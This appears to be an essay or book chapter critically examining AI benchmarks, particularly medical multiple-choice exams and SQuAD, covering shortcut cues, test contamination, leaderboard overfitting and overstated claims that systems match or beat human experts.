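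Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should score the same on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. This claim is too strong. Someone who isn't sure can still answer the original question by choosing the best of four options, but the altered one requires enough confidence to reject three treatments that might each look passable. Exam candidates would probably find it harder too, but the study didn't test people, so it can't show how much harder. Jia and Liang's experiment with distracting sentences was more informative here because they also tested people.

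Suppose Llama 3.3 can produce the right answer unaided for some questions, and for the rest it picks whichever listed treatment looks best. It will get the first group right in both versions and the rest wrong whenever the right treatment is missing. On this rough assumption, the drop implies that it can produce the answer to about 43% of the questions, and that when it can't, it still recognises the right option about two thirds of the time. Random choice would be right a quarter of the time. Llama 3.3 would therefore have a good deal of medical knowledge that it can use only when the right answer is listed. Its exam score of 81% would overstate how well it does when a doctor asks an open question, even though recognising the right option is a legitimate way to answer a multiple-choice question.

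A fairer alteration would reword a question without making it harder for someone who knows the subject. Griot and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Jack Gallifant and colleagues replaced drugs' brand names with generic names, or the reverse. Models lost up to 10% of their performance, a much smaller loss than most of those in the Bedi study. A doctor may also hesitate over an unfamiliar brand name, but swapping names comes closer to isolating how much models depend on familiar words.

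The way researchers select questions can also lower scores. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) describes an audit of 16 models that altered only the MedQA questions each model had first answered correctly. Every model therefore starts at 100%, and its score can only fall. Suppose a model reliably answers 80% of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest. It will get 85% right, and about 6% of those correct answers will be due to chance. If a harmless change of wording makes it pick at random again on those questions, it will get three quarters of them wrong, and its score will drop from 100% to about 96%. This effect can't account for a very large fall, but researchers should subtract it to make a fair comparison.

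### An exam about an organ that doesn't exist

Griot and colleagues tried to remove medical knowledge from the test altogether. A doctor on the team invented an organ, the Glianorex, and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions from it, for a total of 488. The same models also translated the questions into French.

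None of the models that took the exam had seen the textbooks, so knowledge of the Glianorex couldn't help them. The 14 models Griot and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, averaged 63.8%. Two doctors who had recently taken at least one part of the US licensing exam each answered 100 of the English questions and scored 27%, about what guessing would give. They told the team they had mostly guessed.

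To see where the models' points came from, Griot and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, the options without the questions. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% on the full items. Its written reasoning often mentioned exam technique. It favoured answers that were more specific than the others, for example, or that looked more carefully constructed. An invented item shows how this could work:

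> Which treatment is most appropriate for advanced Glianorex degeneration?
>
> (A) Rest; (B) Antibiotics; (C) A Glianorex biotransplant followed by hormone modulators; (D) Surgery

Glianorex degeneration is fictional, but option C still looks like the right answer. Option length doesn't seem to have been the cue, since the options DeepSeek-V3 chose weren't significantly longer than the alternatives.

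This is the nearest medical equivalent to Kaushik and Lipton's question-only and passage-only tests. The objection about base rates doesn't apply, because an imaginary organ has no patients and therefore no base rates. Some answers may have come from sensible analogy, such as treating an invented autoimmune disease like a real one, but the doctors could have done that too, and it doesn't seem to have helped them.

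The weakness is that language models wrote both the right and the wrong options, and may have given the right ones a style that other language models can detect. Griot and colleagues used two different models to write the questions to guard against this, but both may share the same stylistic patterns. Two doctors rated the quality of the questions at nearly 7 out of 7, so the questions looked like exam questions to people, but they could still contain cues that people can't see. Examination boards have had decades to remove giveaways from real exam questions. The 63.8% is therefore good evidence that models can exploit such cues when they exist, but it is a poor guide to how many MedQA contains.

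Griot and colleagues also compared each model's score on the English Glianorex questions with its score on MedQA. Models that scored higher on MedQA tended to score higher on Glianorex, and MedQA scores accounted for about 60% of the variation in Glianorex scores. Griot and colleagues suggest that part of the progress on medical benchmarks may come from better pattern recognition. That may be right, but larger models tend to be better at most things, so they could improve at both medicine and guessing without one causing the other.

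They also report a comparison from earlier work that is more worrying for developers. Meerkat-7B, a small model trained on exam-style questions, scored 18.6% higher on medical benchmarks than the model it started from. Meditron-7B, trained on a much larger collection of clinical text, gained only 4%. Practice questions can teach both medicine and test technique, but these results give developers who want a higher score a reason to choose them over clinical text.

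### The same weaknesses in 2026

A common objection to these studies is that the models were old. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day before the Bedi study appeared in August 2025, and every model in that study now has a successor. Bowman's warning about outdated failures applies to medicine too.

The older results already show signs of improvement. The two models that Bedi and colleagues class as reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops in score when the right option was removed. In the Microsoft team's test with swapped pictures, GPT-5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o on the altered items. But GPT-5 had fallen from 83.3%, while GPT-4o had gained five points from 36.7%. A newer model can do better on a stress test and still show a larger gap between its ordinary and stress-test scores.

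In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran a related test in September 2026 on 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from MedQA and other medical benchmarks, then repeated most of them without the answer options. They used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check whether each free-text answer matched the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model did worse.

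Some of that fall comes from the questions. Without listed choices, "What is the most appropriate next step?" can have several acceptable answers, but the answer key lists only one. Still, doctors who consult a model don't usually supply four options, so the lower figure may be closer to what they would get.

The two largest drops were those of MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, Google's specialised medical models from 2025. Llama 3.1 8B came out in 2024 and lost less, so age alone doesn't explain this. The result fits the suspicion that medical training can partly be training for exams, though two models from one company are weak evidence. The 14 models included no Claude or Gemini model, so the result may not hold for those.

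Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested some of those systems on 32 real cases. Most of the cases were orthopaedic, and nearly all included images. They used the public versions of seven products, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 doctors reviewed the grades. The systems passed 47 of 224 attempts, or 21%, and none passed more than 8 of the 32 cases. The graders listed several recurring faults, including trusting a misleading history over the image.

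The 21% doesn't estimate how well these products do on ordinary patients, because doctors chose each case for a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss. Several of the wrong options were also mistakes the systems had already made when answering freely. This is a milder form of the practice Bowman criticised, building a test from a model's own errors. The cases still show that systems with nearly perfect MedQA scores can fail on images in ways those scores wouldn't predict. Claude Fable 5, for example, failed 25 of the 32 cases.

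Six of the patients appeared twice, once with options and once without. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a system passed in one format and failed in the other. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the format, but they also observe that answers varied from run to run, so a system may fail the same question on a second attempt. Six of the 16 reversals came from a single neck case, which all seven systems passed without the options but only one passed with them. That looks like a real effect of the options. To tell whether the format caused the other ten, the researchers would need to ask the same question twice in the same format and count how often the result changes.

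## Reused test sets and leaked questions

The shortcuts described so far are in a test when it is released, and a model can learn them without seeing any test questions. A score can also rise because information about the test has reached the system or its developers. People tend to use "training on the test" for three different ways this can happen.

Adaptive overfitting happens when developers repeatedly adjust their systems to raise the score on one test set. They may never see the questions, but they can learn a little about the hidden answers from each score. Contamination means that the training data includes test questions or their answers. Training on the test task means using training questions of the same kind as those in the test, such as four-option medical vignettes, but none from the test itself.

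| | Score on fresh questions of the same kind | Does hiding the test help? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | Drops | Partly, because published scores still leak information |
| Contamination | Drops | Yes, if the test was never public |
| Training on the test task | Holds up | No |

### How a hidden test leaks

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor can submit a list of answers and see the exact score. If the competitor changes one answer and resubmits, the score goes up or down by 0.1 percentage points, which reveals the right answer to that question. After about 1,000 submissions, the competitor has the whole answer key without understanding any of the questions.

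*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs fewer submissions. The competitor submits lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then takes the most common answer to each question among them. With 400 random lists and 1,000 questions, about 200 lists survive, with an average score of about 51.3%. The majority vote combines their small advantages and scores about 64%. On fresh questions, guesses combined this way would average 50%.

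Few researchers would do this on purpose, but an honest team does a milder form of it when it tries many versions of a system and keeps the one that scores best on the test.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to reveal less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows for a single team (they track errors, so the version here is turned round to track accuracy):

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point.
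2. When a submission arrives, the program works out its score but doesn't show it yet.
3. If the score beats the team's best published score by more than one step, the program publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, the program shows the old best score again.

Six submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual score | Score needed | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
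| 1 | 70.3 | Any | 70 |
| 2 | 70.9 | Above 71 | 70 |
| 3 | 69.2 | Above 71 | 70 |
| 4 | 71.6 | Above 71 | 72 |
| 5 | 72.8 | Above 73 | 72 |
| 6 | 73.4 | Above 73 | 73 |

Submission 2 did better than submission 3, but the team sees 70 both times and can't tell which changes got a few more questions right by luck. The published score started at 70, so it can change at most 30 more times, however often the team submits.

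On an ordinary leaderboard, the error an attacker can produce grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes it ten times as large. Blum and Hardt proved an upper limit on the Ladder's error that grows by only about a quarter over the same range.

The Ladder also hides small, real improvements. With a one-point step, the top F1 on SQuAD 1.1 could have changed only about four times between September 2018 and 2020. A competitor who opens many accounts can also collect more information than the rules intend. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the organiser then needs more test questions, roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

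Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, using 1,785 real submissions to a contest run by Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction competitions. The ranking barely changed, because there had been little overfitting to prevent. They suggest that competitors may have used the test only to check whether their latest system clearly beat their previous best, which is close to how the Ladder would make them behave. A leaderboard can therefore be easy to exploit in theory and still give accurate scores in practice. Checking whether SQuAD's scores were accurate required writing new questions.

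### New questions for old SQuAD models

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built four new test sets for SQuAD. For the first, they drew 48 unused articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles that the SQuAD team had used, in versions from around June 2016. They gave crowdworkers the same instructions and the same time per task, with pay adjusted for inflation. For the other three, they used the same procedure on *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

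They then ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard, including BiDAF, BERT and XLNet, exactly as the teams had submitted them. As a human comparison, members of the research team practised on 500 old questions and answered about 1,000 from each set. The average drops in F1 from the original SQuAD were:

| Source of the passages | Models | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 2.7 |
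| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Miller and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of adaptive overfitting to the original test, and that seems right, or at least any effect was very small. If years of competition had overfitted the models, the newest should have lost the most on fresh Wikipedia questions, because their developers had the most past scores to learn from. The losses hint at this pattern, with one version of BiDAF losing 0.7 points, a large BERT model 1.9 and XLNet 2.7. But the researchers, who answered the questions themselves, also lost 2.7 points from the same starting score as XLNet, and tuning to the old test can't explain their loss. The new answers are probably a little less consistent, which would lower the highest scores most. Across all the models, each extra point on the old test came with 0.92 extra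 points on the new one.

Scores on SQuAD's development set, which is public and constantly used by developers, also matched scores on the hidden test, except for three entries whose developers had trained on the development set. This contamination was easy to spot because those entries scored much higher on the development set than on the hidden test.

The systems' scores dropped on Reddit and Amazon text, but the researchers' own scores hardly fell, so the new questions weren't simply harder. The team also compared answer types, grammar and kinds of reasoning across the sets, but these explained little of the difference. Training on more datasets helped one system, Delphi, a good deal, but many others gained little.

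Progress on SQuAD still carried over to the Amazon reviews, where a one-point gain on SQuAD came with an average gain of 1.36 points. BiDAF scored 21.0 points lower on the reviews than on SQuAD, and XLNet scored 13.4 points lower. Developers who worked only on the SQuAD score would therefore have improved their systems on product reviews too, although XLNet's 81.7 was still far below the researchers' 92.1.

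SQuAD models' scores did not drop much on fresh Wikipedia questions, as we would expect if the models had memorised the test. Hiding the test questions, which SQuAD did from the beginning, did not prevent the losses on Reddit and Amazon text or the mistakes that Jia and Liang caused by adding a distracting sentence. A model that answers by matching words will do about as well on new SQuAD questions as on old ones, because crowdworkers following the same instructions leave the same cues.

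The finding covers systems submitted by early 2020. Most learned to answer questions by training on a dataset their developers knew well. Developers trained later LLMs on much of the public web, and often can't say exactly what the training data included.

### Public questions in medicine

MedQA has much less protection than SQuAD because its test questions and answers are public. A developer could easily train a model on them by accident.

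*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked 56 medical benchmarks against a list of good practices and found that 49 did nothing about contamination. Few used even simple precautions such as a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that the organisers put in the test files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably seen those files. The survey counts missing precautions, so it doesn't show how many questions models have seen.

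The most direct way to check for leaked questions is to search the training data. Google's researchers did this for Med-PaLM 2 in 2023 and found long stretches of matching text for only about 1% of the MedQA test questions. This is reassuring about that model, but an exact search misses reworded questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts taken by AI agents, notes this weakness and adds that models can also learn from datasets derived from a benchmark. If a revision website changed the invented thyroid patient from the first section into a 36-year-old teacher with a pulse of 52, the wording would no longer match but the answer would be the same.

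Developers can also check their training data for leaked test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, none of them medical. The team searched for identical text and near-duplicates, and also compared meaning. This is clearly better than exact matching alone, but it covered only the tasks the team was adding, and the test items may have been in the model's earlier training data.

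Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, but they can give a model the first half of a question and see whether it continues word for word. Microsoft researchers tried this with GPT-4 in 2023 and found no sign that it had memorised the US exam questions they tested. A word-for-word continuation is strong evidence of contamination, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the question wasn't in the training data, because a model may recognise the right answer to a question it can't reproduce.

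The best check is probably to write new questions of the same kind and compare scores, as Miller and colleagues did. This works on any model and requires no access to the training data. In medicine it is expensive, because doctors have to write the questions and someone has to establish that they are no harder than the originals. Questions that an exam board wrote after a model's training ended would also work, if the board agreed to share them.

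Without such a comparison, nobody knows how much contamination has raised MedQA scores. For example, a model that would get 90% of new questions right would score 95% if it had memorized the answers to a random half of the test. That five-point error is modest in a rough estimate of the model's medical knowledge, but serious when comparing two products.

### Practice on the same kind of question

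Even an unleaked test can favour a model trained on similar questions. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, who studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), don't regard such training as cheating. A developer who knows that customers will look at multiple-choice scores may sensibly include multiple-choice questions in the training data, as a teacher sets past papers before an exam. But when one model has had much more of this training than another, people can mistake the difference in scores for a difference in ability.

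The team's solution is to train every model on the same practice questions before comparing them. They tested more than 50 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects including medicine, and on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Models released after November 2023 did better than older models trained with the same amount of computing. When the team trained all of them further on the same set of similar questions, the older models largely caught up.

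The newer models had therefore probably done more practice of this kind, and their developers had not found a much better way to turn computing into knowledge. The original scores weren't necessarily wrong. A customer who wants a model to answer multiple-choice questions benefits from the practice, however the model got it. A hospital has little use for multiple-choice answers, so it may learn more from comparing the models after equal practice. But that comparison requires permission to train the models, which many companies don't give.

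Even a few training examples of a task may raise a model's score on it. *Task Contamination* (2023) looked at Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that other teams had made by giving Meta's LLaMA extra training. Vicuna's extra training data contained 33 examples of the task in RTE, a test of judging whether one statement follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA on that test. Alpaca scored 3.1% higher with no such examples in its data. Some of Vicuna's gain therefore probably came from the extra training in general, and the 33 examples may not explain the rest, because the two datasets differed in many other ways.

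Medical AI developers openly train their models for MedQA, which comes with its own training set. Google used those questions to train Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on the test. Google found only a small overlap between the model's training data and the test questions, but this does not show how much of the score depended on familiarity with the exam.

### The June 2026 dispute

In June 2026 a dispute about contamination turned into one over which product doctors should use. *Nature Medicine* published the study mentioned earlier, in which researchers from NYU Langone Health in New York and the University of Texas at Austin found that general-purpose models beat two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Neither TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* nor Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) names a funder for the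 study.

The study used three tests. The first two were samples of 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, whose free-text answers a panel of three AI models graded. The scores were:

| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

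The third test used 100 real questions that doctors had asked an LLM. Twelve clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three rating each answer. The general models again scored highest, and the two specialised tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes three objections from OpenEvidence. It argued that other models had already seen common benchmark questions and their answers, that HealthBench rewards style, such as a particular email header, and that the study originally contained only these two flawed tests. The peer-review record supports the last point. The researchers added the doctors' questions because reviewers worried that the people who design benchmarks and the people who train models share too many methods and institutions.

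The contamination objection is reasonable, since MedQA is public and a gap of five or eight points is about the size that memorised answers could produce. But contamination could explain OpenEvidence's lower score only if the general models had seen more of the test than OpenEvidence's system had, and the company doesn't disclose what its system is built on. If all the general models had a similar advantage, Claude Opus 4.6 should also have been well ahead, yet it answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence. TechTarget reported that the company later advertised a perfect MedQA score.

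Contamination is also unlikely to explain the result of the third test, because the doctors' questions were not public. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, were not involved in the study, and both told Spichak they found this test the most convincing. Ghassemi added that overall ratings would favour general models because they write more fluently. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that outsiders couldn't reproduce the result because the researchers had released only some of the questions.

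OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It claimed that the authors had asked for access to its software to build a competing tool and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone, one of the authors, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the journal required.

Later the same month, a preprint by Feng and colleagues reached the opposite result. They work at several American universities and hospitals and have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company helped to plan and carry out the data collection and to pay the doctors who took part. The team's statistician analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which.

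The researchers took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. They showed 149 doctors pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty and asked which was better. On accuracy, doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 45.0% of the time, preferred GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and rated them equal in the remaining cases. Doctors also preferred OpenEvidence to Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its largest advantage was in the quality of its sources.

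There is reason for caution here too, because only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors the company emailed completed the survey, and about half of those who did already had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's wins on accuracy exceeded its losses by 34 percentage points among doctors with accounts and by 23 among the others, so loyalty or habit may explain part of the result but probably not all of it.

The obvious explanation for the disagreement is the source of the questions. General models won on the NYU team's questions, which came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while OpenEvidence won on the questions Feng's team took from OpenEvidence. Doctors may well ask the two tools different things, and each company has presumably tuned its product to the questions it receives. If so, the effect is similar to what Miller and colleagues found when they tested SQuAD models on Amazon reviews instead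 of Wikipedia.

It can't be the whole explanation, though. Feng's team also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and doctors still preferred OpenEvidence, by a smaller margin. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model on questions from the same benchmark. The earlier tests ran from autumn 2025 to February 2026, according to Prasad's *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, and the products had changed since then. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies, so much of the reversal probably comes from the grading. An AI panel that marks each answer separately may favor different qualities than a specialist who chooses between two answers.

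To separate these causes, researchers could have the same doctors grade the same systems on both sets of questions, using both methods. They would need the NYU team's full set, which the team has withheld. Feng's team has published all 620 of its questions with the answers and ratings, so anyone can check its work, but developers can now also train on the questions.

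## How scores became claims of human-level skill

Claiming that a system reads or diagnoses better than people requires a human score to compare with the system's. Readers tend to look closely at the system's score and take the human one for granted. SQuAD's human score came from crowdworkers who spent about 24 seconds on each question.

### SQuAD's human score

After one worker wrote a question and marked its answer, Rajpurkar and colleagues had at least two others answer it by selecting the shortest sufficient span of text. The team suggested a pace of five questions every two minutes, or six cents an answer at $9 an hour. They treated the second answer as the human attempt and scored it against the others.

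Suppose three workers highlight the reason the invented Kelder Point light stopped working. They choose "a winter storm", "a winter storm cracked its lamp room" and "storm". All three have understood the passage, but the second answer, which counts as the human attempt, is compared only with the other two. It matches neither, so it gets 0 on exact match and 0.5 on F1. A system that gave the same answer would get full marks, because the rules compare a system's answer with all three. A program that copied the second worker on every question would therefore score 100%, while the workers it copied scored about 82%.

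Many of the human "errors" come from deciding where an answer begins and ends. On the first version's development set, the human F1 was 95.4% when the answer was a person's name but 82.4% when it was a verb phrase. Systems could learn the usual length of an answer from more than 87,000 training questions, while the workers got no feedback on their answers.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, acknowledged that the old method probably underestimated human accuracy. For the new version, the Stanford group collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and used the majority answer as the human attempt.

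Miller and colleagues practised on 500 questions before testing themselves, and their results give some idea of how much the usual human figure underestimates human performance. They reached an F1 of about 95 on the original SQuAD, roughly four points above that figure and level with the best models of early 2020. The comparison is approximate because they answered development questions and the usual figure comes from the test set. Still, a little practice and care seem to raise human scores by several points.

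### January 2018

In early January 2018, Microsoft and Alibaba each submitted a system that beat the human figure on exact match. The test had 9,533 questions, so the percentages convert into numbers of correct answers:

| | Exact match (%) | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 82.304 | 7,846 |
| Alibaba | 82.440 | 7,859 |
| Microsoft | 82.650 | 7,879 |

Alibaba's system beat the crowdworkers by 13 questions, and Microsoft's beat them by 33. A score on a test of this size has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so a new set of questions could easily have reversed the order. No system passed the human F1 score until September.

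The companies made larger claims. In a headline dated 16 January, Microsoft claimed it had built a system that could answer questions about a document as well as people can. In *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, the company's chief language scientist, Luo Si, welcomed "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

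Luo also said that machines could now answer objective questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy. He may have been thinking of the first example in the SQuAD paper, which asks what causes precipitation to fall. The passage says that it "falls under gravity", and the accepted answer is "gravity", which isn't a very good answer to the question of what causes rain. A system can find that word when given the right paragraph, but SQuAD doesn't test whether it could find the paragraph.

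The press went further. Fortune ran a Bloomberg story under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). The story described a quiz of more than 100,000 questions, roughly the size of the whole dataset, including the questions developers use for training. Fox Business used the headline *Microsoft Created AI That Reads Just as Well as Humans*.

Researchers objected almost at once. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, wrote in a post reproduced by The Next Web that the test showed machines could highlight relevant passages. Ming Zhou of Microsoft's own research laboratory in Beijing said people were still much better at understanding the complexity and nuance of language.

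The British fact-checking charity Full Fact rejected a version of the claim that CNN had reported. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) quotes one of SQuAD's creators as saying that even elementary school reading tests are harder. It also gives an example of a vague question that lowered the human score. When asked for the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker chose "Edinburgh" and two chose "Scottish Parliament building".

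Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told journalists that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not to measure human ability. That is a fair account of what the score could support, but the 2016 SQuAD paper itself labelled it "human performance" and cited the gap between it and the team's model as a sign that the dataset was a good challenge. The researchers had used the gap to show how far machines had to go, so they should have expected companies to announce that it had closed.

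Jia and Liang had already published the strongest evidence against the headlines, their experiment with distracting sentences, in 2017. *Grading on a Curve?* (2020), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, wrongly dates the experiment to a few months after the headlines. The article is right, though, that the scores were real and only the conclusion was wrong.

### Human scores on other language tests

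*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the human figures for SQuAD and for SuperGLUE, a collection of ten tests of language understanding. The best systems had also beaten the human figure on six of the ten SuperGLUE tests.

On most of these tests, people and systems had not answered the same questions. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test the systems took. They got 89% right. With so few questions, chance alone could move that figure by about six points either way. The best system in Declerck and colleagues' comparison scored 92.4%, so its lead could easily be due to chance.

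Pay also varied a lot. Workers earned $3.60 an hour on one test and $23.75 on several others, while pay on another went unreported. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some human scores. This seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

The answer keys contained mistakes too. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is "true". In another key, "Mass of the object" is right and "The object's mass" is wrong. A careful reader will lose points on such items, but a system may learn some of the key's quirks from training questions written by the same workers.

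Declerck and colleagues conclude that nobody had good grounds for calling the systems superhuman, but that the same evidence doesn't show that people were still better. They recommend putting about as much effort into training and motivating human participants as developers put into their systems, and publishing who the participants were and how they answered. The human score also has to fit the claim. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion, but showing that a program reads better than the average adult doesn't require a champion reader.

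### Radiologists and CheXNet

Two months before the headlines about reading, SQuAD's first author, Rajpurkar, had made a similar claim in medicine. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported that their neural network could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They trained it on 112,120 public images from 30,805 patients of the US National Institutes of Health.

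Four radiologists and the network each labelled the same 420 X-rays. The team had no laboratory results showing which patients had pneumonia, so it compared each reader's labels with those of the other readers. It again used F1, this time counting images instead of words. If two readers each call 20 images pneumonia and agree on eight of them, precision and recall are both 8/20, so F1 is 0.4.

The radiologists' average F1 was 0.387 and CheXNet's was 0.435. Roughly speaking, when one radiologist saw pneumonia, another agreed four times in ten. CheXNet scored higher because it agreed with the radiologists a little more often than they agreed with each other. SQuAD's human score also measured agreement between people, although its crowdworkers agreed far more often.

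Agreement with radiologists can be evidence of skill. Suppose each radiologist reads 80% of images correctly and their mistakes are independent. Two radiologists will then agree on 68% of images, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. A program that reads 90% correctly, and whose mistakes are also independent, will agree with each radiologist on 74%. On these assumptions, a program that agrees with the radiologists more than they agree with each other must be more accurate than they are. But the mistakes may not be independent. If the program and the radiologists all take the same harmless shadow for pneumonia, the shared error raises the program's score.

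The radiologists also had less information than they would at work. They saw only a single frontal image of each patient and had no medical history, whereas doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from coughs, fevers and blood tests. The network had no history either, so the comparison was even, but it tested only the labelling of images. The result also does not show how well the network would do elsewhere. Zech and colleagues, who used images from the same public collection, found that such networks can do much worse at an unfamiliar hospital.

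Later papers omitted some of these details. *Predicting intubation support requirement of patients using Chest X-ray* (2020) cites CheXNet among systems that detect pneumonia "with radiologist level accuracy", but CheXNet's comparison used F1 scores and involved four radiologists.

### Passing the doctors' exam

Developers could claim human-level skill on licensing exams without testing any people. Candidates have needed to answer roughly 60% of questions correctly to pass the US exam. Google's models reached about 67% on MedQA in December 2022, so the company presented this as the first pass by an AI system. It later described Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5%, as performing at an "expert" level. But Jin and colleagues had published no human score for MedQA, so the label was not based on how experts had scored on those questions.

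The borrowed pass mark is also slightly easier to reach on MedQA, which drops one wrong option from each question. A candidate who knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 60% on average with five options and 62.5% with four. Google's models scored high enough to pass either way, so this difference matters less than the question of what a pass means.

An exam can work well for people because it isn't the only check on them. An American doctor also needs a medical degree and at least a year of supervised hospital training, during which senior colleagues can see how the trainee examines patients, handles uncertainty and asks for help. Licensing boards use the written exam to catch candidates who get through all this without knowing enough. Relying on the exam alone would be much riskier, even with human candidates.

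In 2014 John Norcini and colleagues found that among doctors in Pennsylvania who had trained abroad, the hospital patients of those with higher scores on one part of the US exam died at a slightly lower rate. Because all these doctors had also completed supervised training, the finding concerns the difference that exam knowledge makes among people who already have the other skills. We can't infer from it how a program without those skills would do.

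Exam writers also have little reason to test what every candidate can do, because a question that everybody gets right doesn't separate good candidates from bad ones. A licensing board doesn't need to check that a medical graduate can tell a shoulder from a knee, but some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested reported a torn knee ligament on a shoulder scan. An exam for models would have to test many abilities that examiners can safely assume a person has.

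Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and two colleagues argued in *NEJM AI* in February 2025 that medical AI researchers should stop relying on these exams. She said in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that most people want these systems for other work, such as summarising notes or talking to patients. The exams also draw on doctors' knowledge and leave out that of nurses and other staff.

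Raji worries most about the effect on hospitals. She told Science News that much of the optimism about medical AI began with exam scores and is now leading people to try these systems on patients. The same article cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations used real patient data. Alaa and colleagues found that 40% did, but they counted only highly cited papers.

She also said that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how well even real doctors perform. Norcini's result suggests that this is an overstatement, but her argument doesn't depend on it, because the exam could predict doctors' performance quite well and still predict a program's poorly.

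### Tests named after abilities

Headlines like those of 2018 kept appearing. In 2024 *Nature* announced that AI now beats humans at basic tasks, citing the AI Index's figures for reading comprehension, image classification and other skills. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks: Really?* She mainly argued that a system can beat people on a benchmark named after a general ability without being better at the ability itself.

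She gives four reasons. The system may have seen the questions in training, practised on very similar ones, or used shortcuts. Fourth, even if none of these has happened, a machine's test score may not correlate with real-world performance the way a person's does. The licensing exam has this last problem, and keeping the questions secret wouldn't solve it.

Mitchell calls names such as "reading comprehension" wishful mnemonics, because they describe what the designers hope their test measures. A more literal name for SQuAD, such as "finding answers in Wikipedia paragraphs", would have led to much less striking headlines in January 2018. Her argument is about what we can conclude from a score, so it holds even if a system really does read better than most people. It doesn't imply that machines are always worse than their scores.

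*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, was presented at a workshop in 2020 and published in fuller form in 2021. It argues more broadly that researchers treat some benchmarks as if a finite collection, sorted from one point of view, could stand for vision or language as a whole. The paper compares these benchmarks to a museum in the children's book its title refers to, which claims to contain everything in the world. The Muppet Grover visits rooms for things such as carrots and tall objects, then finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

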